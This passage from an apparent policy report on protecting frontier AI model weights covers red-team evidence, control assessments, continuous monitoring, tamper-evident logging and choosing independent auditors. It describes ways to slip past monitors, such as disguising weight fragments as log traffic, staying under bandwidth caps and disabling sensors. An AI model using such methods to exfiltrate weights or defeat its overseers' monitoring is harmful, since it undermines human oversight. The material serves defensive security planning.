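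Nobody at the agency detected the team during the attack. A bug in one of the team's tools once caused 8 gigabytes of traffic in a single afternoon, and the agency's software didn't flag it. The compressed weights of Model M take up half a terabyte, so a thief could send them out at that rate in 63 afternoons.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, about another infrastructure organization, is more encouraging in places. The team's phishing emails to 13 employees failed because a safeguard the team didn't know about blocked the malicious file. The team then found a web shell, a small program for running commands on a server remotely, that someone had apparently left behind after an earlier security test. A lab should require its testers to remove such tools when they finish. The organization's own security staff had already reported a flaw on the same server, but its leaders had given fixing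 it low priority.

The team controlled the network's logins about two weeks after getting in. But after CISA reported the flaw, the defenders began hunting for intruders and cut the team's access to four machines. They also noticed that someone was using a powerful stolen key at unusual times. The team never found a way into the networks that run industrial equipment. So a detailed report of a successful attack can contain good evidence about particular defenses.

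Three cases don't give a success rate. CISA publishes them to teach other defenders, so it has reason to choose instructive ones and might never publish an exercise in which every attack failed.

### Confidence in controls, and what testers did to them

A larger set of tests comes from the Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed them in its 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. The tests ran from 2012 to 2017 and covered weapons still in development. Nearly all the major programs that underwent operational tests had flaws that could compromise their missions. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data, a fifth the size of Model M's compressed weights.

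The weapons have changed since then, but the review is still useful because it compares officials' confidence in their controls with the results of attacks. Many program officials, including some whose systems had never been through a cybersecurity test, told GAO that their systems were secure because of the controls they had applied. Test teams routinely defeated such controls. One system gave users only the access their roles called for, a control an assessor would probably mark "satisfied". But it didn't encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

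Officials also told GAO that penetration tests are a better sign of security than compliance documents. This is the judgment of experienced people, not a measurement, but the test reports make it credible.

Test attacks do little to improve security if nobody fixes the flaws they find. One program had fixed only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the next team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Program officials said they had a solution but hadn't put it in place, and blamed a contractor. An outsider who had read only the first report could have wrongly assumed that the program would fix the flaws.

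The tests had limits that probably made the weapons look more secure than they were. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Testers mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and looked for the easiest way in rather than every flaw. In at least one case, they weren't allowed to attack the contractor's corporate network, which the weapon relied on.

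Some program officials made the opposite complaint, that the tests were unrealistic because the testers received design information an enemy wouldn't have. Testers and officials from the National Security Agency replied that real attackers have far more time and money, and that the extra information made up for some of the difference. Their argument was better, and it also justifies giving a red team a head start at an AI lab.

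The Pentagon's test office later faced the problem of an outclassed red team. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) describes the office's fiscal 2018 report, which found that red teams were having a harder time breaking into military networks. But the office estimated that the defenses weren't improving faster than the adversaries. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes its warning about a gap between the red teams and the most advanced attackers. A run of clean tests can mean that the defenders have overtaken the testers while the real attacker is still ahead of both, which is the 51 percent case for an AI lab worried about states.

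### What only a control assessment can reach

Despite these cases, labs should keep assessing controls and not rely on red-team attacks alone, because a red team may never test some of the most important protections for weights.

Testers can't find out in twelve weeks whether a lab checks the backgrounds of the people it hires, but an assessor can read the vetting records of everyone with access to the weights and ask why any are missing. Even if the rules let testers offer a bribe, one engineer's refusal would be little evidence of how the others would respond. An assessor can also learn in an interview whether any one of three people can use the encryption keys alone, in which case a thief needs to corrupt or deceive only one of them. Testers who go in through the login service may never find out who holds the keys, and they may never reach a backup disk in another building.

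Control assessments are also easier to repeat than red-team exercises. Two assessors who run the same script on the same permissions should get the same list of accounts, and if they don't, one of them can find the error. The outcome of a red-team exercise may depend on who opens an email. In CISA's 2022 exercise, two of the first seven targets fell for the message. If each target had a two in seven chance of falling for it, then about 9 percent of the time none of them would have, and the team would have had to look for another way in even though the organization was no safer.

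A thorough assessor could have found more instances of many of the faults that CISA's teams exploited. In the 2022 exercise, one site had gone more than a decade without changing the password for the account that underpins the network's login tickets. An assessor with a script can list every old password on the network. A red team moves on once it finds the one it needs, so it can miss others that the next intruder would have used.

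The best argument for control assessment is that it can explain why a defense works. When testers fail to steal the weights, the lab may not know whether its defenses stopped them or they chose the wrong route. Suppose assessors trace every connection out of the machines that hold the weights and measure that the hardware lets through no more than 250 kilobits per second. That limit applies equally to an intelligence service and an amateur, provided the attacker has to use those connections and can't tamper with the hardware. The assessors would need evidence on both points, from building security and from the supply chain. Together, the measurement and this evidence can support a claim about attackers whom no hired red team can imitate.

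### What only an attack can find

Assessors mostly check what someone has documented, and CISA's teams used several openings that no one had documented. The defenders in the third exercise didn't know the web shell existed. At the federal agency, the team moved from the agency's network into another organization's through a trusted connection. CISA writes that regular assessments and audits rarely test such paths because of network ownership, legal agreements and vendors who disclose little. An AI lab that keeps its weights with a cloud partner has similar connections.

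A person trying to break in also has much more reason than an assessor to look for faults that can be combined, as they were in the weapon system whose unencrypted messages revealed an administrator's password.

The difference is greatest for safeguards that depend on people. An assessor can confirm that a lab has working intrusion-detection software and someone assigned to read its warnings. But in one weapon system in GAO's review, the software correctly identified the testers' activity and the operators ignored it because its indicator was always red. On another system, testers forced a reboot and the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed. A careful assessor could set off an alarm on purpose to see what happens, and some do, but doing this repeatedly without warning anyone amounts to running part of a red-team exercise.

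Test attacks are therefore better evidence than a control assessment for a claim like the one about Model M, which concerns ten professionals with $1 million. A lab can hire people who are roughly that good, so their failure would support the claim, and their success would come close to disproving it. The control assessment should still be done first, partly because it's wasteful to pay skilled attackers to find old passwords. For a claim about a state's best operators, the control assessment matters more, and the lab has to rely on limits that assessors can measure and on an argument for why the attacker couldn't get around them.

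### Replacing the invented numbers

All of this would be easier to apply if someone knew the real figures for the table. The people whose views shaped the security agenda by Gekker and colleagues, more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh in importance. That suggests they don't think the existing ones are good enough. (Irregular has the same conflict of interest here as it does over red-teaming.)

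Outsiders should rely on a protocol only if there is evidence that it is both valid and consistent. It is valid if labs that pass are harder to steal from, and consistent if two competent teams assessing the same lab reach about the same result. A consistent protocol could still be worthless if every team checks the same irrelevant things.

The obvious way to measure validity is to compare assessment results with later thefts, but so few leaks of model weights are known that there is little to compare. Ordinary breaches are far more common, but counting them can mislead. A company that monitors its network well will discover more of its breaches, so it can appear less secure than a company that monitors poorly. Companies with the most to steal may buy the best controls and also attract the most skilled thieves. If certified companies suffer fewer breaches, that may be because careful companies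 are more likely to seek certification. Any study that links compliance to breaches has to separate these effects before a regulator can use it.

Red-team results avoid the problem of undiscovered thefts, because the testers know whether they got in. Assessors could grade the controls at several labs and seal the grades, and one red team could then attack all the labs under the same rules. If the labs with the best grades held out no longer than the rest, the grades would not be measuring resistance. The comparison would apply only to attackers about as skilled as that team.

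There may be too few leading labs for a study like this to detect anything but a very large effect. A government institute could get more data by building, say, 20 copies of a typical weight-storage cluster, hiding known faults in half of them, and having several teams assess each copy without knowing which were faulty. The pass rates for sound and faulty copies would fill the table's two middle columns, and disagreements between teams would show how consistent the protocol is. The teams would probably do worse on real clusters, which also contain forgotten backups and departed employees' files. If they couldn't tell sound from faulty even on the simpler copies, insurers would have little reason to rely on a pass from them.

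## Keeping the evidence current with continuous monitoring

Suppose a competent team assesses all six places that hold Model M and finds nothing wrong. A week later, an engineer gives the whole research department access to a backup folder to rescue a failed training run. The report is still accurate for the day of the assessment, but an insurer who reads it six months later wants to know how the lab is protecting the weights now. Continuous monitoring can provide newer information if the lab checks the right things often enough and the insurer has reason to believe the results.

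### How quickly a finding goes out of date

An AI lab adds chips, moves training runs between clusters, updates software and hires people, and any of these changes can undo a safeguard that assessors tested. Configuration drift is the gap between a system's intended settings and its actual ones. A program can often detect drift by comparing the two. Dempsey's *Automation Support for Security Assessments* uses this comparison to automate tests from SP 800-53A.

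Suppose changes that break a tested control occur at random, once every 90 days on average. The chance that none has occurred after t days is e^(−t/90), where e is about 2.72. A finding that the control works therefore has a 72 percent chance of still being true after 30 days and a 14 percent chance after 180. The right-hand column of the table shows how much of the time the control would work if the lab rechecked it at the interval in that row and immediately repaired any fault it found.

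| Days since the last check | Chance the finding still holds | Share of the time the control works, if the lab checks this often |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 98% |
| 7 | 93% | 96% |
| 30 | 72% | 85% |
| 90 | 37% | 63% |
| 180 | 14% | 43% |
| 365 | 2% | 24% |

With yearly checks, the control would be broken about three-quarters of the time. The Model M claim also depends on six places at once. If each has a control that breaks at this rate, independently of the others, the chance that all six controls still work after 30 days is 14 percent.

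The 90-day figure is invented, and a lab should estimate its own rate by counting the new faults each check finds. Folder permissions probably break more often than that, and a hardware limit on outgoing data less often. Changes also tend to come in bursts, for example in the weeks before a release. A broken control doesn't mean the weights have been stolen, since other safeguards may still hold.

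### NIST's six steps

NIST published its guide to continuous monitoring, SP 800-137, in September 2011 and hasn't revised it since. In the guide, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011) point out that every tool collects data at separate moments, even if only a second apart, so monitoring is never literally continuous. An organization only has to look often enough to make sound decisions, which could mean every minute for one control and once a year for another.

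Continuous monitoring takes place at three tiers. At the top, the organization's leaders decide how much risk they will accept. The middle tier covers its main lines of work, which at an AI lab might be training models, doing research and serving customers. The bottom tier is the individual computer systems, where staff collect most of the data.

A lab could use NIST's six steps to look for copies of Model M that are missing from its inventory:

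1. Define the strategy. The leaders decide what they can tolerate, such as no unlisted copy older than 24 hours, and the teams that run each system work out how to meet that limit.
2. Establish the program. Staff choose what to measure, how often and with which tools. They might plan a nightly scan of all storage for files that resemble the weights.
3. Implement the program. The scans run, and people check what the scanner can't reach, such as disks in a safe.
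4. Analyze the data and report. If the scan finds an unlisted file, someone has to work out whether a researcher forgot to record a checkpoint or an intruder is preparing to send it out. The system's owner hears at once, while the authorizing official might get a monthly summary.
5. Respond. The lab can delete the copy, add it to the inventory with proper protection, or accept the risk and record why. If it changes a control, it assesses the new version.
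6. Review and update. The lab asks whether the scan still covers the right systems and runs often enough.

For the last step, Dempsey and colleagues give the example of an organization that checks its inventory weekly for six months and finds few changes, all correctly recorded. It might then check every two weeks or every month. Checking less often is sensible for an ordinary office but riskier for weights, because a thief needs only one unlisted copy. Months of clean results could also mean the scanner has stopped working.

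Dempsey and colleagues warn that dashboards can create a false sense of security. They compare using figures from unassessed controls to using a broken or uncalibrated scale. If a scanner can't open encrypted folders, for instance, a long row of zeros on the dashboard is very weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Monitoring therefore has to build on an assessment of the controls, including the ones that produce the monitoring data.

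### Control CA-7 and how often to look

Control CA-7 requires a lab that adopts the NIST catalog to monitor its security. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring* reproduces the control's current wording, under which the lab must choose measures and set how often it will monitor them and assess its controls. It must then carry out the assessments, monitor the measures, analyze the results together, act on them, and report to designated people on a schedule.

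NIST leaves the measures, frequencies and report recipients blank, so a lab could satisfy the control by counting missing software updates every quarter and reporting to one manager once a year. FedRAMP doesn't fill them in either, but it refers cloud providers to separate, more specific monitoring rules.

According to Open Security Architecture, the moderate and high baselines add an enhancement, CA-7(1), that calls for independent assessors to monitor the controls. This may reassure an insurer more than it should, because in SP 800-137 NIST asks only that assessors be independent of the system's operation, so they can be the lab's own employees.

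SP 800-137 lists factors to consider when deciding how often to check each control. An organization should more often check controls that change quickly, protect important systems, have known weaknesses, or support other controls, such as the server that stores the logs. New information about attackers or software flaws may also justify more frequent checks.

Different parts of one control may need to be checked at different frequencies. In account management, an organization can check the types of account it uses infrequently, because they rarely change. But people leave often, so it should check much more frequently that it has closed their accounts. For Model M, a lab might compare the permissions on the weight files with the approved list every hour, measure outgoing traffic constantly, and review background checks once a year.

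Some events should prompt an unscheduled check. NIST's examples include security incidents, new information about threats, and significant changes to a system. If a lab moves Model M to a new cluster, it should check the controls there before the weights arrive, even if the next scheduled assessment is two months away.

### Judging the monitoring program itself

A companion manual, SP 800-137A, *Assessing Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) Programs* (Dempsey, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2020), helps an assessor decide whether an organization's monitoring program is sound. It lists 128 statements for the assessor to judge. One is that staff follow the monitoring procedures at the documented frequencies. Others cover whether the organization has a monitoring policy, whether the results reach the people who assess risk, and whether staff follow the procedures for responding to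 what they find.

The assessor gathers evidence from documents, reports and interviews, and by default uses the same two verdicts as SP 800-53A. Some statements form chains across several of the six steps. An assessor could use one such chain to check that the lab's policy calls for complete data on all six places that hold Model M, that its procedures cover each place, and that staff have actually collected the data.

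This assessment can expose a monitoring program that exists mostly on paper. But the assessors don't retest the controls or check whether particular results are correct. A lab whose scanner overlooks compressed files could still do well because it runs the scan every night, as its procedures require.

A favorable result also depends on choices that a short summary may leave out. An assessment can stop after any of the six steps, and one that stops after the first covers only the strategy. The organization also chooses how to combine verdicts from different tiers. If the leaders have a good policy but the team that runs the weight cluster ignores it, the lab passes under one sample rule in SP 800-137A, which uses the higher tier's verdict, and fails under another, which uses the worse verdict.

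A lab can also state in its strategy that a subject is irrelevant. If it says that it doesn't use outside service providers, the assessor looks for evidence to the contrary and, if there is none, marks every statement about them satisfied. If the lab might keep weights in a partner's cloud, an outsider should ask how the assessor checked the claim.

### Audit findings that lapse

The expiry clause in the Model M claim follows a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues, who also propose connecting monitoring to the findings that outsiders read. The company would keep a current record of whether the conditions behind each finding, such as the model version or how it deploys the model, still hold. If an important condition changed, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it.

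They would also match the timing of audits to the speed of change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened. Automated monitoring would cover rapid changes such as configuration drift. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organization that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to seek an amendment to its approval.

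The Model M claim already lapses if the lab adds a location or raises the bandwidth cap. The lab could also have it lapse if an unapproved account can read the weights or if the monitoring data has a gap longer than an hour. Without the condition on gaps, a lab could keep a claim in force by switching off the sensor that would have detected a violation.

The hard part is deciding which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI, and they warn auditors against overreacting. If every software update suspended a finding, the finding would rarely be in force, and readers would start to ignore the suspensions. But a lab that decides for itself which changes matter has an incentive to call them minor.

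The lab and its auditor could agree on much of this in advance. After a routine update, the lab might rerun automated tests of the permissions and the bandwidth cap, and the finding would remain valid if both passed. A move to a new cluster would suspend the finding until an assessor had examined the cluster. Insurers should treat a suspended finding as missing evidence rather than as evidence of weak security, because a lab that expects to be penalized for every suspension will be tempted to hide changes.

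### Five measures for model weights

Ordinary security metrics, such as the number of missing software updates, are only loosely related to whether someone could copy a weight file. A lab could start with five more directly relevant metrics. One uses planted test events, which harmlessly imitate part of a theft, such as an unapproved account opening a dummy weight file.

| Measure | What it can show | How a lab could make it look better | What an outsider could safely see |
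|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that can read the weights | How many logins would give a thief access | Have several people share an account, or grant access only between counts | The number and its trend, without names |
| Unexplained copies | Whether the inventory is complete for the storage the lab searched | Search only known servers, or add every copy it finds to the inventory and call it explained | The number, their ages and the share of storage searched, without locations |
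| Outgoing data against the limit | The most that could have left through the measured connections | Leave out a connection, or report a long average | The peak rate and the six-month total, after a delay |
| Age of unresolved findings | How long the lab leaves known faults open | Close and reopen findings, or reclassify them as accepted risks | Ages and severity, without descriptions |
| Time to detect a planted test event | Whether the sensors and staff notice that kind of event | Warn the staff, or tune the alarms to the test | The results, once the lab has fixed whatever it missed |

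A change in the number of accounts means little without an explanation. A fall from 400 to 60 is good news if the lab removed people who didn't need access, but bad news if it moved users to shared accounts.

Outgoing data is probably the most informative of the five, because it can rule out some thefts even when nobody knows what the traffic contained. Suppose the six places together send out an average of 100 kilobits per second for six months. That is about 197 gigabytes, less than half the size of Model M's compressed weights, even if a thief had sent all of it. The argument works only if the lab has measured every connection, and it doesn't cover weights carried out on a disk.

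The lab should report the six-month total because a longer average can be misleading. An average of 127 kilobits per second over a year adds up to half a terabyte, the size of the whole compressed file. If the cap had failed, that much data could have left in a few days, and the yearly average would still look like half the limit.

An average age can also hide an old finding. If 19 findings are 5 days old and one is 300 days old, the average is under 20 days. An outsider should also ask for the age of the oldest finding and a separate count of accepted risks.

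How quickly a lab needs to detect an intruder depends on how fast the intruder can take the weights. If the cap works, an intruder who goes unnoticed for three days can send out at most about 8 gigabytes, less than 2 percent of the compressed file. At 100 megabits per second, the intruder could send out the whole file in about 11 hours, so detecting the theft on the third day would be too late.

### FedRAMP's move to automated evidence

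FedRAMP already has cloud companies send monitoring results to people outside the company. According to FedRAMP, providers under its older process, Rev5, share system scans and updated lists of planned repairs at least monthly, and scans by an independent assessor at least yearly. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that in 2026 FedRAMP itself criticized this monitoring as effectively only periodic vulnerability scanning. Such scans would probably miss the open backup folder.

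In March 2025 FedRAMP launched 20x, a new process that relies more on automated evidence. Providers show that they achieve a set of security outcomes instead of describing hundreds of controls at length. FedRAMP's *2025.05 20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) explains that they can often show this automatically from their technical settings. The second pilot required automated checks for at least 70 percent of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

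The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* gave providers seven days to complete each round of automated checks, or three days at a stricter level. At the drift rate in the first table, checking this often would keep a control working 96 to 98 percent of the time. Checks on people and procedures were due every three months.

If the checking process itself failed, the provider had to treat the failure as a vulnerability. Assessors had to examine whether the automated checks were complete and whether anything had compromised their integrity. They couldn't rely on screenshots, except to judge the process that produced them. An AI lab could adopt all these rules without joining FedRAMP.

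FedRAMP issued its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June 2026. It will stop accepting applications under the older Rev5 process in June 2027 and expects existing Rev5 approvals to end by the close of 2028, according to GRC Report's *Proof Over Paperwork*. The vendor InfusionPoints (2026) reports that the final rules still treat failures in the detection process as vulnerabilities, and now treat out-of-date entries in a provider's security records the same way.

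FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires providers to send a report every three months. The report must disclose reportable incidents or attest that there were none, and for most classes of approval it must also list major changes and accepted vulnerabilities. An AI lab's insurer would benefit from seeing the accepted vulnerabilities, which a plan of repairs can omit. Most providers must also hold a quarterly meeting where government customers can discuss the report.

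FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an independent assessor to examine most services every year. For services still on Rev5, assessors can spread the full set of controls over three years, but they must recheck any control that failed last time. Providers must show that a safeguard is in place and that it works. For a firewall, this could mean showing the assessor its rules and the traffic it has blocked.

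A report every three months is still slow for a control that breaks once every 90 days on average. It has nearly a two in three chance of breaking before the next report. The yearly assessment and quarterly report are useful to outsiders mainly if the provider checks its own systems much more often.

Several of the current indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) would help protect weights. Under these indicators, providers review their systems for drift, limit outgoing traffic, give users and devices only the access they need, generate inventories automatically, and keep central logs that are hard to tamper with. But none of the indicators sets a numeric limit on outgoing traffic. They also apply to the cloud service that a government agency uses, and that service probably wouldn't include a research cluster with an unreleased model.

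### When the lab runs the sensors

FedRAMP's providers collect their own data, and an AI lab would too. A lab that wanted to hide a problem could delete alerts before a regulator saw them, or never install a sensor on an embarrassing system. Even an honest security team might filter out real alerts that it mistook for false ones. An intruder with an administrator's account could also alter the records. NIST's control enhancement CA-7(6), as reproduced in Cloudaware's *CA-7(6) Continuous Monitoring*, addresses this by calling on an organization to ensure that its monitoring results are accurate, current and available, but the organization chooses how.

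Tamper-evident logs make it harder to change records afterward. Each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. A lab could get around this by recalculating every later hash, unless it had already given a recent one to an outsider. Sending a 32-byte hash every minute takes only about 17 megabytes a year and doesn't reveal what is in the log.

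The outsider can later ask for the full log and use the hashes to confirm that nobody has rewritten it. But hashes don't help if the log was false or incomplete from the start, for example because the lab never monitored a connection or an intruder disabled a sensor before opening the weight file. Hardware attestation, a signed report from a chip about the software it runs, could help show that nobody had replaced the logging program.

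Planted tests can catch some problems that tamper-evident logs miss. An outsider arranges for someone to set off a suspicious event without telling the security team when, then checks whether the alert appears in the lab's reports. If it doesn't, either the sensors failed or somebody removed the alert. If the team can't tell planted events from real ones, it also risks being caught every time it hides an alert.

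It takes a fair number of tests to learn much. A team that misses one such event in five has about a 7 percent chance of catching all 12 in a year of monthly tests, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of catching 30 out of 30. The tests should also vary, or the lab may learn to recognize them. Someone at the lab usually has to help set them up, so the team may find out about them in advance.

Planted tests also make a log without alerts more informative. Suppose an insurer starts with a 5 percent estimate that someone will steal a lab's weights during the year. If the monitoring would catch 80 percent of thefts, a year without an alert lowers that estimate to about 1 percent. If it would catch only 20 percent, the estimate falls to only about 4 percent. A 20 percent detection rate is plausible, since the defenders in CISA's 2022 exercise reacted to only three of 13 conspicuous actions. A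 state's best operators would presumably be harder to notice than a planted test, so the insurer should assume a lower detection rate for them.

A lab could also send copies of its records to an independent custodian, so that neither the lab nor an intruder could delete every copy after a theft. The records should leave the lab within minutes, because an intruder who had control for a day could alter a daily batch before it was sent. The custodian couldn't fill gaps left by a missing sensor. Its copies would also be worth stealing, since they might contain the names of people with access and the addresses of the servers that hold the weights.

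The lab could encrypt the records before sending them and keep the key. This would protect the records if someone broke into the custodian's systems, but the lab could refuse to unlock them if its weights were stolen. Splitting the key between the lab and a third party wouldn't solve this if opening the records required both parts. It might be better to divide the key among three parties, any two of whom could open the records, so that the lab couldn't block an investigation alone.

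Live monitoring data is especially sensitive because an intruder who read it might learn which faults were still open and whether the defenders had noticed anything. FedRAMP prohibits providers from irresponsibly including sensitive details in their quarterly reports that would probably harm the service if disclosed. An insurer setting next year's premium loses little by getting a summary a few weeks late, but a regulator who might have to act during a theft needs urgent alerts. The lab could send those alerts through a separate channel without sharing the rest of the data.

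An intruder can also use a feed to steal the weights. If the machines that hold Model M sent out logs at 50 kilobits per second, an intruder who disguised pieces of the weights as log entries could remove nearly 100 gigabytes in six months, a fifth of the compressed file. The bandwidth cap therefore has to include the logs. Sending only hashes would use almost none of the allowed bandwidth, but the full log would then stay at the lab, where an intruder could delete it.

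## Choosing the assessor and deciding what outsiders may see

The access lists, scan results and repair plans behind the Model M claim stay inside the lab. An insurer who wants to rely on them needs an assessor to examine them and report back. What the insurer learns depends on who the assessor is and how much the lab lets them disclose.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires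 or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the accord does leave these questions open. A company could hire a firm founded last month by its own former security chief and argue that it had met its commitment.

### Five kinds of assessor

| Assessor | Independence | Skill | Access | Cost |
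|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own staff | Low, since the lab pays and promotes them | Know the systems best, but may share the builders' blind spots | Potentially everything, at any time | Salaries |
| A firm the lab chooses and pays | Moderate, since it wants the next contract | Often strong in ordinary security, less often in protecting weights | Whatever the contract allows | From about $300,000 to well over $1 million |
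| An accredited firm the lab pays | Somewhat better, since it can lose its accreditation | At least a tested minimum | Whatever the contract allows, perhaps with standard terms | Similar, plus the cost of accreditation |
| A government team | Independent of the lab, but not of its government | May have intelligence about real attackers | By agreement or legal power | Public money |
| Several teams that someone else chooses | Highest | Broadest | Broad, but more people learn the lab's secrets | Several times the cost of one team |

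The dollar figures are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues for audits of whole AI companies or systems, so a check of weight security alone might cost less.

The lab's own staff are the most likely to hear informally that a research team keeps an extra copy of the weights, but they are also the least likely to tell an insurer. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit departments too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

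Outside firms have plenty of experience with penetration tests and common certificates such as SOC 2, but much less with protecting model weights. A firm could therefore competently run its usual checks on laptops and customer data but never ask about checkpoints.

Governments already test AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Those tests examined what the models could do, not how well the labs guarded them. A government that assessed a lab's security would have to persuade foreign customers that it was reporting honestly, and the lab might worry that the government's intelligence agencies would want a copy of the weights.

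Using several teams helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. If three independent teams each have a 40 percent chance of missing a flaw, all three will miss it about 6 percent of the time. But if they all start from the same incomplete inventory, they will all overlook the same copy of the weights. Each extra team also adds to the risk of a leak. If each of the three has a 2 percent chance of leaking something damaging, the chance that at least one does is nearly 6 percent.

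### What NIST means by independent

Enhancement CA-2(1) calls for independent assessors in control assessments, as CA-7(1) does for monitoring and CA-8(1) for penetration testing. In its discussion of CA-2(1), NIST adds that assessors shouldn't assess their own work or act as advocates for the organization that hires them.

As with monitoring, the assessors can come from another part of the same organization, and the authorizing official decides how independent they must be. This is reasonable for a federal agency, because that official bears the consequences of a bad assessment. At a lab, the audit department could assess a cluster that the research department runs, even though both answer to a chief executive who wants to release the model. An insurer who reads that the requirement for independent assessors was satisfied can't tell whether anyone from outside the lab took part.

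NIST suggests asking whether the system's owners were involved in hiring the assessors or could influence them. An insurer should ask this too. But the enhancements set no limit on how much of an assessment firm's income may come from one client, and no waiting period before an assessor takes a job at the lab.

Brundage and colleagues want both, along with limits on audit firms consulting for the companies they audit. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Many experts in the field own such shares, so extending the ban to everyone on the team could leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let these experts do narrow technical tasks if the audit firm discloses their holdings.

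### When the lab pays

A firm that reports serious faults in the security around Model M may not get next year's contract. AEF-1, the first standard for AI evaluators, requires that payment not depend on the results, but an assessor who gets the same fee either way still wants to be hired again. Evaluators who need early access to a lab's next model have a similar reason to soften their criticism.

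One remedy is to limit the share of a firm's fees that comes from any one client. Other professions often become concerned when that share reaches 10 or 15 percent. AI has so few leading developers that such a limit is hard to meet. A specialist with six clients who paid equally would get almost 17 percent of its income from each. Under a 10 percent limit, a firm would need at least $10 million in annual fees to accept a $1 million audit. A large accounting firm could manage that easily, but perhaps not Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator that Brundage and colleagues estimate has 15 to 20 staff.

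A strict limit could thus push labs toward large firms that know less about AI. A large firm could lead the audit and hire specialists for the technical work. The specialists would then depend on the large firm for their next job, and only indirectly on the lab.

Someone other than the lab could also pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry-wide levy, but they don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence about how well they work. Insurers are attractive because they want to know the true risk, but they care mainly about their own losses. If a policy pays at most $50 million and a theft could do $5 billion of damage to other people, the insurer has no financial reason to buy an audit as thorough as the $5 billion risk would justify.

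A levy wouldn't need to be large. Auditing six companies once a year at $1 million each would cost $6 million, less than a tenth of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4.

Who chooses the assessor probably matters more than who pays. A lab could pay the whole bill and still have little influence if another body assigned the firm, fixed the fee in advance and decided whether the same firm returned the next year. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body to accredit and fund assessors, so that safety claims no longer rest "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. "Entirely" is a slight exaggeration, because government institutes also test some models, but the description fits most evidence about weight security.

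### An auditor for the auditors

An independent payer can still hire a bad assessor. Financial auditing faced the problem of bad assessors when the energy company Enron collapsed in scandal after the firm Arthur Andersen had approved its accounts. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges.

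Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for AI that would write standards, accredit audit firms, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation for serious failures. They also suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. For weight security, this would show whether two competent teams reach the same verdict on one lab, which nobody currently knows. The non-profit could also investigate a firm that had passed every client it examined.

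Its board would need many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries to keep either industry from controlling it. Several governments could appoint board members to make its standards credible abroad. All this would require legislation and probably take years.

Some US states have started on parts of it. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an annual independent audit. California is creating a register of AI auditors, bans unregistered ones, and has told a state agency to convene groups to write standards. Virginia is studying how to license auditors. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised lawmakers on several of these. A register shows who may do an audit, so its value to an insurer will depend on the standards, which the California groups still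 have to write.

Many of the people recommending more audits could earn money from them. Gekker and colleagues are unusually open about this. They disclose that the three authors work at Irregular, that two of them own part of the company, and that its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the paper's priorities. RAND asked its reviewers to check whether the method could have favored the companies involved. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate models for labs. These interests don't make the recommendations wrong, since people who do the work know the most about it. But a regulator deciding how much auditing to require should also consult people who won't be selling audits.

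### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusion. They are meant to show the difference between two honest assessors who both conclude that a lab protects its weights, one after three weeks of reading and the other after two years on site. AALs don't rate how secure the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could provide strong evidence that a lab's security is poor.

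| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can't detect | Estimated cost | Forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
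| AAL-2, moderate | Months; several systems, internal records, interviews across departments | Negligence; basic security failures; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; changes that undermine earlier findings | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
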